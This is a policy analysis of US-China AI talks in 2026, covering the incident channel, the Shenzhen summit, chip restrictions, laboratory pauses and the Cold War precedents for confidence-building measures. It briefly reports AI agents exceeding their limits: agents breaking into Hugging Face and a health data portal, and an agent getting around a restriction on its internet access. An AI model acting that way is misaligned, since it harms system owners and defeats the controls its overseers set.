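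Opponents within each country may object to surveillance even if the rival gains nothing from it. Alexander replies that the rules for chips would resemble American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. The comparison works better for chips than for research, because inspectors checking research could have to monitor scientists' computers and review their papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

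## What have Washington and Beijing agreed and refused?

By late 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious accidents. They had not agreed to limit AI development or to let inspectors into each other's data centres. Much of the pressure to go further came from inside the American AI industry.

### Calls to slow down

Employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

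Only international cooperation requires China's consent. Amodei thinks American companies can start to slow down without it, but the size of their lead over China limits how far they can slow down alone.

Others made stronger appeals in November. Alexandr Wang, who helped propose MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he could hardly imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

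### The September summit

The two governments began the year's talks with little trust. Before President Trump visited Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" theft of American developers' most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication. Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

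Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry calls this meeting the first AI dialogue and places it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The talks therefore began between officials who already knew each other from negotiating tariffs. This probably made the talks easier to start, but it also means a trade dispute could interrupt them.

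After Xi's visit, which ended on 25 September, each government published its own account of the agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
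| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The commitments are almost identical, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency, lists the same ones. The main difference is the name of the technology. Berkowitz reported that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses the term for AI in general, while researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people.

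A Chinese official who reads that the United States must win the "SI race" might think Washington has adopted a plan to build AI that surpasses people, when whoever said it may only mean that American companies should stay ahead. American analysts already have a similar problem with a Chinese phrase that can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI.

Three days after the visit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all". He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) adds that Bessent had also suggested discussing autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In his reported remarks, Guo neither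 accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

### Bessent's speech and the new chip restrictions

Bessent described the plan in more detail on 10 November, at a New York dinner for the National Committee on US-China Relations. Each government would be able to warn the other promptly of a serious AI incident. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping AI under human control, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

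At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relationship. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Bessent planned to discuss AI with Chinese officials at that month's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

Two days later, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state-run China Daily, welcomed the talks but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. It urged Washington not to turn technical questions into political ones or divide countries into rival camps.

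On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to The Straits Times. American officials can defend this as a way to preserve their lead while they negotiate. A Chinese official who already doubted American motives would have seen the timing as further evidence that the United States wanted to hold China back.

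The measures could also change the American estimate of Chinese compute. Rented chips abroad are among the hardest parts of that compute for outsiders to measure, and this part will shrink if Chinese developers lose access to them. But some developers may turn to smuggled chips, which are even harder to count.

### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and a more specific account from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

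No written statement released after the talks includes that understanding, VOA notes. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article also raises the question of whether human involvement would mean a commander approving a whole operation once or confirming every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

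In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version goes further and covers all major military actions. It would not slow an intelligence explosion, however, because a laboratory can automate all of its research without giving AI control of any weapon.

At a press conference on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because superintelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. Trump did not explain what the guardrails would require or when officials would negotiate them.

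The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. The two teams had been discussing the agenda and participants, partly online.

### What each government refused

Trump opposed the slowdown that American AI executives had called for, because he thinks the main thing is not to lose the lead to China, according to the Russian news site sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. In Shenzhen he rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI on the same day that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

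Trump is less opposed to rules negotiated with China alone. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided the rules do not destroy trillions of dollars of value. A pause would probably not meet that condition, because investors have valued AI companies on the expectation of rapid progress. Trump also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and someone who believes that will see a large disadvantage in pausing while China continues.

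Bessent wants to stay ahead partly for defensive reasons. He told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that American laboratories offer the best protection against them. Not all such attacks do come from Chinese models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Accidents like these give American officials a reason to want a warning system even if they trust their own developers more than China's.

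Washington has also refused to sell China its best chips. Trump wants to allow sales of older ones only and said he would accept no sales at all, though he acknowledged that China would then make its own. He opposes letting American companies build data centres abroad.

Beijing's position on slowing down is less clear, because its official statements concern dialogue, human control and the role of the United Nations. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, rejected slowing down at a forum in Hong Kong, arguing that development comes first and that fears about AI do not justify rules that hinder it. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their designers' limits or change their own goals, according to sia.ru, which cites the South China Morning Post for his speech.

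Gao's exception would not restrict most automated research, since an AI system can speed up research without changing its own goals. But the exception overlaps with Bessent's concern about agents that nobody can control, so the two countries could agree on rules for such agents while continuing to race.

Chinese officials might accept limits that Gao opposes, since an adviser's speech is not government policy. They might also distrust a slowdown that Americans propose, as the Global Times distrusted Amodei's, and American chip restrictions make such suspicion easier to justify. A pause at current levels would keep the United States ahead, so Chinese leaders who suspect that the pause is meant to do this would want something in return, such as access to chips.

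### The laboratories' own pauses

American developers stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider halt to training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

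The pauses show that a company can interrupt valuable work when it fears an accident, without a treaty or knowing what China will do. They are weaker evidence that a company would hold back for years, because OpenAI made up for most of August's lost work by using other models, and a two-week pause uses up only about an eighth of a four-month lead.

The pauses were also a weak signal to Beijing, because a developer that has lost control of its agents has good reason to stop whether or not it wants to cooperate with China. A Chinese official could learn from the pauses that American laboratories take some risks seriously, but not whether the US government would keep an agreement.

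It would be hard to tell how a Chinese developer had responded to OpenAI's August pause. The developer would have done much of the training for any model released in September before the pause, so the release could not show that it had sped up to take advantage. A shift of chips from customers to research would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see how a company divides its chips. A Chinese laboratory that slowed down after an accident might keep quiet about it, because admitting the accident could bring new rules at home and suspicion abroad.

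### The dialogue as a confidence-building measure

War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to make their conduct more transparent and to communicate in a crisis. These measures do not limit AI development or change which country is ahead, and nobody inspects or enforces them.

The best-known example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. An AI channel could do the same after an accident. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A quick warning with technical details could prevent retaliation.

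AI can also create a crisis by producing false information. In the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, false intelligence produced by AI almost "started a war" between Washington and Beijing, according to War on the Rocks. A channel would let officials check such a report before acting on it.

The two governments' statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different triggers for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, proposed sending one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental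 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Chan's threshold would miss most of what an analyst wants to know about a rival's research, because a laboratory could automate its work without harming anyone, and neither government would then have anything to report. Triolo's threshold would reveal more, because an agent that escapes during a test shows what an unreleased model can do. That also gives developers a reason to oppose it. Triolo expects the channel to last only if it protects sensitive information.

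A lack of warnings would be weak evidence against a secret programme, because a government that hides a programme has good reason to hide its accidents too. Suppose American analysts put the probability of a covert Chinese programme at 10%, and the chance that such a programme would have a reportable accident within a year at 50%. A year without a warning would lower their estimate to about 5% if Beijing reported every such accident, but only to 9.5% if it reported one in ten.

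Exchanges about testing might help analysts more. If American and Chinese evaluators used some of the same tests of models' research ability, each could interpret the other's published results more easily, though a developer could still withhold its best model. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. To address an intelligence explosion, the rules would also have to cover internal use, since a laboratory would use its best systems for research before releasing them.

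### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

The Cold War gives some reason for optimism. After setting up the hotline, Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both countries, which began handling cyber incidents as well in 2013. War on the Rocks adds that once rivals share expectations about behaviour, a departure from them can serve as an early warning.

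The US and Chinese militaries already have a working arrangement of this kind for maritime safety. At their annual talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, they reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and agreed on an agenda for a 2027 meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). The AI dialogue has no written rules yet for the two sides to review in this way.

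Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to accept limits. He still thinks the talks could help each government understand the risks.

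Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the military information it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Negotiators can also come to value the talks for their own sake and lose sight of the original goal.

The Cold War steps took a long time, too. Twenty-four years passed between the hotline and the agreement on the centres, whereas even a monitored pause lasts only about 19 months in Gan's main scenario. The hotline may not have caused the later agreements. The first limits on nuclear missiles came in 1972, when each side could already count the other's launchers by satellite.

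The channel could still lead to something larger if it prompts each government to learn more about its own AI companies. Triolo thinks both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, because a government cannot warn a rival about an accident it has not heard of. In the United States, such a rule could also require companies to report how far they have automated their research. Chan and colleagues found that existing laws do not adequately cover this. Washington could adopt the rule without China's consent, and would then have a more reliable measure of American research automation to compare with its estimate of China's.
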